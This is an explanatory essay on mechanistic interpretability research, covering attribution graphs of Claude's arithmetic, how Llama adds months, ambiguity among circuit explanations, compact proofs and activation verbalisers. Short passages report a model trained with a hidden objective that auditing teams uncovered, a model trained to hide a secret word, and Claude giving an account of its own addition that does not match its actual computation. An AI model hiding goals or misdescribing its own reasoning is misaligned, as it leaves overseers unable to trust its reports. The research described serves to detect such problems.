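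With attention fixed, the effects of features on one another add up. The strength of an arrow is the activation of the feature it starts from, multiplied by the weight connecting the two features. If one feature has an activation of 4 and a connecting weight of 0.5, it contributes 2 to the next feature. If another contributes −0.5, the total is 1.5. The graph for a short prompt can have millions of arrows, so a program keeps only the nodes and arrows that matter most to the answer. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth while losing about 20 percent of what the graph explains. The researchers then group similar features by hand and label each group.

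A graph describes the replacement model, which could produce the same outputs as the original in a different way, so the group treats the graph as a hypothesis and tests it on the original model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tested the Dallas example. Their graph had a route from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" together to "Austin". When they turned down the Texas features and turned up California features found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", so the step through Texas is real. But the graph also had arrows straight from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model appears to use both of the routes that were indistinguishable in the printout.

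### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues also made a graph for the sum 36 + 59. The model finds the answer by two routes at once. One estimates the sum's rough size by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get something near 92. The other finds the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 makes a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

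Both routes pass through what the researchers call lookup features, such as one that is active when the numbers end in 6 and 9. The model needs this intermediate step because a feature can't detect a sum directly from the two numbers. Suppose a feature should be active whenever the sum is 5. It adds one contribution from the first number and one from the second, and is active if the total is positive. Together, the totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 contain the same four contributions as the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two totals are positive, at least one of the other two must be positive as well, so the feature is also active for a pair that doesn't add up to 5.

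The interventions mostly matched the graph. When the researchers suppressed the features for the last digit of 36, the rough-size route hardly changed, and the model output 98, as if both last digits were 9. When they suppressed the features for the last digit of 59, the model output 91, although treating both last digits as 6 would give 92. Ameisen and colleagues therefore warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

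The lookup feature for 6 and 9 does the same job in other settings. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, at the point where the year should come. The journal published its first volume in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model gave the year as 1998. This is good evidence that the feature is a working part that the model reuses across prompts.

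They also asked the model how it had added 36 and 59. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. That is the schoolbook method, but the graph for the longer conversation had the same two routes as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately, and that its explanations imitate those in its training text. The people who chose stockings in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment also gave a plausible reason that left out what had influenced them.

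### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and even those describe only a small part of what the model does.

Some failures come from the error terms, which make up the difference between the replacement and the original. Researchers mark each error term on the diagram, but nobody can say what it represents and no arrows lead into it, so it leaves a gap in the explanation. In one test, somebody asked in scrambled letters for software to steal passwords, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error terms, so nobody could trace how the model had recognised the request.

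Others come from holding attention fixed. A model that reads "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" will predict "Sally". The graph correctly traces this to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it came after "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows that the model answered B because it had marked B as correct, but not how it had picked out 1945. Ameisen and colleagues write that when attention is the important part of the computation, their graphs can be "essentially useless".

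The graphs also show only active features, and sometimes an inactive one matters more. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question. These are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. When the model makes up an answer about someone whose name it has seen before, it may do so because the name switched these features off. This is another case of double prevention, which a graph of active features doesn't show.

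The features may be too narrow. The researchers found twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, because each feature covered only some of the contexts where "during" comes next. They also mislabelled features, even in arithmetic. Based on examples of text, they thought the lookup feature for 6 and 9 represented sums ending in 5, and discovered the mistake only when they tested it on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. A feature that seems to represent harmful requests has no such complete list of test cases.

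*Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a free library that people outside Anthropic can now use to make these graphs. More people can therefore check the results, but the library alone doesn't fill any of these gaps.

### Six months after August

Feucht and colleagues avoided the error terms by studying Llama itself rather than a replacement. They wanted to know how it answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Earlier researchers had found that language models represent the months in a circle, and small networks add by moving around a circle, so it was natural to expect Llama to add months the same way.

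To find the month six months after August, Llama adds 6 and 8, because August is the eighth month, and gets 14. Later layers then convert 14 into February. The researchers showed this by patching in both directions. When they copied the state for "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, Llama answered "February". When they copied the state for "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, it answered 14, or sometimes 114, and never a month. More than 60 percent of such patches gave the predicted number, counting answers that were too large by exactly 100. The patches also distinguished 9 from 21, although both lead to September.

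Llama's activations contain the circle of months, but the model doesn't use it to do the addition. At the token where Llama gives its answer, the circle appears only several layers after the addition has taken place. A researcher who stopped after finding the circle would have proposed the wrong mechanism.

Finding the real steps also helped the researchers explain Llama's mistakes. Llama often gets "twenty months after October" wrong. When they copied Llama's internal state from questions like this one into an ordinary sum, it gave the right total (30 in this example) in 63 percent of cases. So the addition often works, and the error occurs when Llama converts the total into a month, though a record of right and wrong answers couldn't have shown which step failed.

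This result is more secure than what most attribution graphs provide, but it covers less. The researchers had to guess in advance that the model represents a starting month, a number of months and a total, whereas a graph can suggest steps nobody has thought of. Their experiments show that attention moves the number of months to the last token at about the fifteenth layer, but not why attention selects it. When they changed the total directly, they had to make the signal ten times stronger than normal, so other signals probably affect the answer too.

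Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of those in one layer. Each group of these neurons tracks the total on a circle of a different size, such as 2, 5 or 10. The position on a circle of 10 gives a number's last digit. Llama also uses a circle of 100 for ordinary sums, and the position on it gives the number's rough size. *Close enough?* (2026) cites evidence that the more accurately a model represents its answer on circles like these, the more often the answer is correct.

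These circles look a lot like the two routes in Claude's graph for 36 + 59. Ameisen and colleagues noticed the resemblance to another group's study of such circles from about the same time, but some of their own important features don't fit that study's account. One, for example, is active for numbers that begin with 95. These numbers are not evenly spaced, so no simple combination of circles picks them out.

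## How good the explanations of neural networks are

The circles in Llama and the features in Claude's graph for 36 + 59 may describe the same way of adding or two different ways. Researchers can tell which only if their tests would reject a wrong explanation. In very small networks, where researchers can list every candidate explanation, a great many pass the tests.

### One network, thousands of explanations

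In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, a logical function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. They then looked for explanations of it in the two ways researchers use on larger networks.

One way to explain a neural network is to find a circuit and then work out what it does. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit as a separate network, and 85 of them always gave the right answer. They then tried to label each neuron in a circuit with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched its activations. On average, about 536 sets of labels fitted each circuit.

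A made-up network with two neurons shows how two sets of labels can both fit. The first neuron adds the inputs A and B. The second doubles their sum, subtracts 1 and replaces a negative result with zero. The output is three times the first neuron's value minus twice the second's.

| A | B | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
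| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

A researcher can read a neuron as a gate by picking a cut-off and counting anything above it as "yes". The first neuron means "A or B" with a cut-off of 0.5 and "A and B" with a cut-off of 1.5. The second neuron can also mean either, with cut-offs of 0.5 and 2. So one researcher can say that the first neuron computes OR and the second AND, and another can say the reverse. Both readings fit every row, and both researchers agree that the output is "yes" when OR is true and AND is false.

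Patching can distinguish between them. Suppose we copy the first neuron's value for inputs 1 and 1, which is 2, into a run with inputs 0 and 1. The output becomes 3 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 4, which is still a "yes". This is the expected result if the first neuron means OR, because OR was already true for 0 and 1. If the neuron meant AND, the output should have changed to "no".

The second search by Méloux and colleagues used swaps of this kind. They started with an algorithm, looked for neurons that could carry out its steps, and checked that swapping values between runs changed the output as the algorithm predicted. Both of the XOR algorithms they tried passed perfectly, with a total of 159 ways to assign their steps to neurons. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 8 to 3,700 in this search and from 38 to 910,000 in the first. Networks that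 had to compute several functions at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had fewer neurons available for each function.

Moore's theorems explain why tests from outside can't identify what is in a box, but here the researchers could see and change everything inside. The ambiguity comes partly from the labels they allowed. "Adds A and B" describes the first neuron in the table exactly, and the description becomes ambiguous only if the neuron has to be called a gate. But researchers already have the exact sums for every network, so they need a simpler description, and the usual tests don't always single one out.

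### Rivals, spare parts and different grains

Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as conflicting only if they explain the same behavior with the same kind of simplification but give different steps or put the steps in different places. Such a conflict is a defect because at most one explanation can be right about what a given neuron does. "Llama adds 6 and 8" and a list of the 28 neurons involved don't conflict, because they describe the same process at different levels of detail.

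Two circuits can also both be real if the network has redundant parts. A person can live with either kidney alone, so finding that the left one is enough doesn't show that the right one does nothing.

The company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from the language model Qwen3-32B, which then answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Simba" instead of "Scar". Removing 18 random neurons had little effect. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied how many neurons such a change needs, using three smaller models and questions with an intermediate step. For example, to name the capital of the country that has the Eiffel Tower, a model has to get from the tower to France and then to Paris. For each question, Yavuz picked 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question about the intermediate step. In 26 of 32 cases, the model then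 began its answer with the intermediate step, such as "France".

Yavuz also tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In the 28 cases where the whole group could reverse the model's preference, between one and eight neurons were enough. In 17 of those cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each do it. This happened mostly when the model only slightly preferred the right answer, and the neurons' effects roughly added up. That suggests that all 12 neurons push the model toward "France", and that several different subsets are enough to reverse its preference when the balance is close. It would therefore be a mistake to call any one of these subsets the mechanism.

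Another group of neurons that Yavuz tested passed the usual checks but explained very little. Setting these 12 neurons to zero weakened a model's preference for the right capital by 27 percent, while zeroing random neurons made no difference. But when Yavuz replaced the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals, almost nothing changed. The model needs these neurons for its general operation, but they seem to hold no information about Paris.

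Circuits with different connections can do the same job. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, used an automatic method to find 75 circuits in five language models for a simple copying task, with common words in some runs and rare ones in others. The circuits for common and rare words had different connections, but this doesn't show that the models copy them differently, because repeated searches with the same kind of word also found different circuits. Each circuit also worked on the other kind of word, and in all but the smallest model the connections shared by most circuits gave at least 99 percent of the performance. As a check, the group trained small networks that did use two separate rules, and the same tests detected the difference.

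This reassuring result doesn't always hold. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compares circuits found with different but defensible choices of method, and reports that they are not functionally interchangeable. A researcher who finds two circuits therefore has to test each one on the other's inputs before deciding whether they are competing explanations.

### Clocks and pizzas again

The "clock" and "pizza" networks first seemed to be a clear case of two mechanisms for one task. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, had reason to expect two because the clock method multiplies the two inputs, which a network can do with attention, while the pizza method only adds them and takes an absolute value. They held attention fixed in one network and let the other learn it. When they kept only one circle in the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula accounted for 99 percent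 of the variation in its scores and the clock formula for about 75 percent.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) suggests how a network can have the pizza arrangement that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found and still give scores like a clock's. The pizza networks that Yip and colleagues studied also use a second circle that turns twice as fast as the first. The method fails on the first circle when the numbers are opposite each other, such as 9 and 3. On the second circle, those numbers land on the same spot, where the method works best. Using both circles therefore makes the scores depend much less on how far apart the numbers are.

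The two accounts disagree on a factual question, whether the first layer receives a sum or a product, so one of them must be wrong. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* is compatible with either account because it covers both kinds of network "despite their low level differences". Networks can still really differ, though. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues fed the two numbers in side by side instead of adding their representations, the first layer kept the two angles separate.

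### Proofs that get shorter with understanding

Someone who understands a network should be able to predict its behavior with less work than running it on every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a measurement in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small networks to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. A computer can try all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible lists, and on average the networks got 99.92 percent right.

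These networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is one smaller, and then copy whatever they attend to. If a list contains 12 and 10, the 12 gets about 12 times (3.4²) as much attention as the 10, and the order of the list has little effect.

A proof can use this design to check fewer lists. The network's output is based on a weighted average of what the numbers in the list contribute, so if it gets certain simpler lists right, it must also get the mixed list right. Each simpler list contains only the largest number, the last number and one other. For the list 20, 50, 30, 40, it is enough to check lists made from 50, 40 and 20 and lists made from 50, 40 and 30. That leaves roughly 64³ combinations instead of 64⁴, and a computer can reuse most of the work across them.

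| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every list | Nothing about the inside | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Try only simpler lists | How the network's parts combine | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Group the simpler lists too | Also how attention grows with the number | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |

The guarantee gets weaker because a proof must assume the worst case for whatever it leaves out. Among proofs of one type, the guarantee was stronger for networks whose attention fitted the simple description more closely. That is good evidence that the description captures something real. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using such proofs to grade explanations for accuracy and simplicity together.

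The proofs are an inefficient way to learn a network's average accuracy, since testing it on 10,000 random lists gives the figure to within about a tenth of a percentage point. But a proof covers every list, including rare failures that a random sample can miss. Proofs also save more computation over checking every list as the lists get longer. There are about a billion billion lists of ten numbers, while the computation needed for the second proof grows only with the square of the length.

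The main obstacle to larger proofs is that small errors can add up. If each of ten layers could at worst double an error, a proof has to allow for the error growing 1,024-fold, even if errors nearly always cancel in practice. Gross and colleagues met this problem in a single-layer network. When they simplified several of its tables of weights separately, the worst possible combination of errors was so large that the guarantee became worthless.

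Yip and colleagues extended the method to pizza networks by explaining a step that had remained a black box. Earlier researchers knew that a layer of neurons doubles an angle, but only from running it on every input. Let s be the angle halfway between the two numbers, t the angle of a possible answer, and φ an angle that differs from neuron to neuron. A neuron's activation is proportional to cos(s + φ), or zero if that is negative, and it contributes to the answer's score in proportion to cos(t + 2φ). With infinitely many neurons spread evenly round the circle, the total would be

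∫ max(0, cos(s + φ)) cos(t + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2s − t),

where φ runs from −π to π. This is largest when t is 2s, the doubled angle. The real network has 512 neurons, which approximate the integral just as a row of narrow rectangles approximates the area under a curve. Using this explanation, the group could put a limit on the layer's error without trying every pair of numbers.

People had to write these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to build them automatically from features that a second network has learned. In a small model that writes children's stories, the method gives useful guarantees for single layers but not yet for the whole model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims only to prove that a mechanism found on one input also operates on similar inputs. Its guarantees become looser as models grow and are already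 quite loose for the first layer of GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

Another option is to accept an estimate instead of certainty. If a neuron's total follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average activation after negative totals are set to zero is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, which can be calculated without running the network. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, carry averages and correlations forward like this from layer to layer. For the same amount of computing, their estimates were sometimes more than 100 times better than those from sampling, and the advantage grew as the event being estimated became rarer. So analyzing the weights can reveal things that ordinary testing would miss. But these networks were untrained, with random weights, and the method doesn't identify any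 features or circuits, so it doesn't explain how the network works.

Researchers have also made a more practical comparison between examining a model's internals and testing its behavior. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to have a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it. The three teams with the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth could only prompt the model, and it failed. The successful teams could search the training data as well as study the weights, so it is hard to say how much the weights contributed.

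### Models that describe other models

Nobody can label millions of features by hand, so researchers have language models do it. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 read texts that activated a neuron in GPT-2 and write a short description of what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activations on other texts from the description alone. Of 307,200 neurons, only a little over 1,000 got descriptions that scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match between predicted and actual activations.

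Newer methods skip the sample texts and give the activations directly to a second model, which answers questions about them in ordinary language. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls such a model an activation verbaliser. In 2024 Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt trained one on examples where they knew the answer. For example, if the first model was instructed to talk like a pirate, the second had to predict from the activations alone how the first would talk. In December 2025 Adam Karvonen and colleagues reported that their verbaliser could name a secret word that another model had been trained not to reveal, although they had not trained the verbaliser on models with secrets.

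That success shows that the activations contained the word and that the describer could extract it, but not how it did so. The describer is also a network with billions of weights, so this method explains one black box with a sentence from another. Millicent Li and colleagues found in 2025 that a describer could do well on several popular tests without access to the first model's activations, and that its descriptions often reflected information in its own weights rather than the first model's. If the activations contain traces of a question about France, for example, a describer may mention Paris because it learned the capital in its own training.

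Even a correct description may be of something the model doesn't use for the task, like Llama's circle of months. These descriptions are best used as hypotheses, since they are quick to produce and can include things nobody thought to look for. Researchers can then test a description by changing the activation and checking whether the model behaves as the description implies.

### Beliefs and goals in a network

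Many people would prefer an explanation of a model in the terms they use to explain each other. In 2025 the philosopher David Chalmers proposed propositional interpretability, a programme for describing AI systems by attitudes such as believing that something is true or wanting it to be true. Its most ambitious goal is "thought logging", a running record of all such attitudes that matter to what a system does. A list of active features does not provide this record, because a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge may be active whether a model takes the bridge to be open, takes it to be closed, or is planning a trip there.

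We can predict a chess program's moves quite well by saying that it wants to protect its queen, without knowing how it works. Used this way, belief and desire are a convenient summary of inputs and outputs. They would be intentional links in Elster's sense only if something inside the program played the role of the desire and caused the move.

Kenneth Li and colleagues came close to showing this for something like a belief. They trained a network on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it a board or the rules. They could tell from its activations which squares were empty and which player held each of the others. When they changed the activations to represent a flipped piece, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. This worked even for positions that could never arise in a real game, so the network can't just have memorized them.

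A goal is harder to establish, because beliefs and goals affect action only in combination. Imagine a travel assistant with an internal state that researchers label "believes the bridge is closed". Turning that state on should make the assistant avoid the bridge on the way to any destination, and answer "closed" if someone asks. It should make no difference to a trip that doesn't cross the river. And if the user wants to photograph the bridge without traffic, it should make the assistant send her there. If one internal change had all these effects, the belief would connect many inputs to many outputs through a single state, as thirst did in Miller's argument. If each effect required a separate change, the label would only be the researchers' summary of those effects.

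They would also have to say what makes a state a belief about the bridge. Williams and colleagues point out that philosophers have long argued over a version of this problem, which is what makes an internal state stand for cats rather than for dogs or anything shaped like a cat. The answer might be the inputs that usually cause the state, or how the system uses it. These two criteria can give different answers when a network receives unfamiliar inputs, and then researchers could agree about every activation and still disagree about what the model believes.

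### What researchers mean by "mechanistic"

*Mechanistic?*, a 2024 paper by Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, distinguishes several meanings of "mechanistic" in neural network research. In its narrow technical sense, the word applies only to work that makes causal claims about a network's insides. In a broader sense, it covers any study of the insides. It is also often the name of a community, whose members may call their work mechanistic whatever methods they use.

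According to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, the people who first used the label "mechanistic" studied image classifiers and published much of their work on blogs and forums. Other researchers were already studying the insides of language models and publishing in academic journals. When the first group turned to language models too, the second complained that the newcomers were rediscovering its methods under new names. One such method is probing, in which researchers train a simple classifier to read some fact from a network's activations. Probing is much older than the label, and many people now call it mechanistic, though a probe alone shows only that the activations contain the information.

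In research on neural networks, the meaning of "mechanism" widened largely because two communities merged, whereas in physics it widened because theories with new kinds of activity kept passing tests. Barez and colleagues now count work from the 1980s as part of the field's history, and Williams and colleagues deliberately use the word broadly enough to include both communities.

There is still no agreed formal definition. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka propose "studying the inner computations of neural networks and translating them into human-understandable algorithms", which leaves open how close the translation has to be. The theory of causal abstraction is more exact. It holds that an algorithm explains a network if every change to one of the algorithm's steps has the same effect as the matching change in the network. But *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*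 (2026) objects that this standard is all or nothing, so it can't separate a nearly right explanation from a useless one. For example, the account of how Llama adds months would fail because it predicts the results of most patches but not all.

### The dispute over aims

The label also covers people with quite different goals. In May 2025, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that researchers had spent years and a great deal of money on explaining networks from the bottom up, with little to show for it. Models are complex systems, like the weather or a brain, and in their view nobody should expect to compress one into an explanation that a person can hold in mind. They recommended starting at the top, with patterns spread over the whole network that researchers can detect and control without tracing every connection.

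They could point to a disappointing result from that March. Researchers at Google DeepMind had found that simple probes detected harmful requests better than features from sparse dictionary methods did, especially when the requests were of an unfamiliar kind.

Williams and colleagues reject the charge that mechanistic research is reductionist, because biologists find mechanisms in ecosystems, organs and cells, and none of these levels is the only mechanistic one. They also think it is a mistake to look for a single true way to divide a network into parts. For example, sparse dictionary methods find more and narrower features when researchers allow more units. Many people treat this as a sign that researchers haven't yet found the real features. Williams and colleagues reply that a coarse division may be better for one purpose and a fine one for another, and that researchers should judge each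 by how well it helps them understand causes, predict behavior and intervene.

I don't expect this to satisfy Hendrycks and Hiscott, whose main complaint is about results. It also doesn't resolve the disagreement about the table of AND and OR, where two readings at the same level of detail, for the same purpose, implied opposite results for a swap. Philosophers can help identify disagreements of this kind, which then have to be settled by experiment.

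Neel Nanda, whose group had worked out how a network does modular addition, now leads the DeepMind team. In December 2025, he and his colleagues gave up full reverse engineering as their main aim. In their new approach, which they called pragmatic, they choose a problem that matters for safety, find a task on which they can measure progress, and try the simplest method first, even if that only means reading what the model writes or asking it questions. They look further inside the model when the simple methods fail.

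Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the older ambition that same month. A method that does well on today's test tasks may depend on a shallow regularity that disappears in the next model, and he thinks people who understand the mechanism have a better chance of knowing when this will happen. His group had trained small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. In one of them, the circuit that closes a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark is small enough to draw and check by hand. Such models need far more computing power than ordinary ones of the same ability, and studying them explains less about the models people use than about the sparse models themselves.

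Simon and colleagues compare mechanistic research to biology and want a theory more like physics to go with it. This theory would predict broad quantities, such as how a network's error falls during training, without following individual features, much as the gas law predicts a gas's pressure without following individual molecules. Researchers could pursue both approaches.

By November 2026, Barez and colleagues had listed six research programmes, including the pragmatic and ambitious ones. In the other four, researchers study how mechanisms form during training, trace behavior to its causes in the training data, train models to explain themselves, or automate the search for explanations. Barez and colleagues consider it an open problem when mechanistic understanding is necessary at all, and they say it is unclear whether current methods are good enough to catch the dangerous failures that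 tests of behavior miss.
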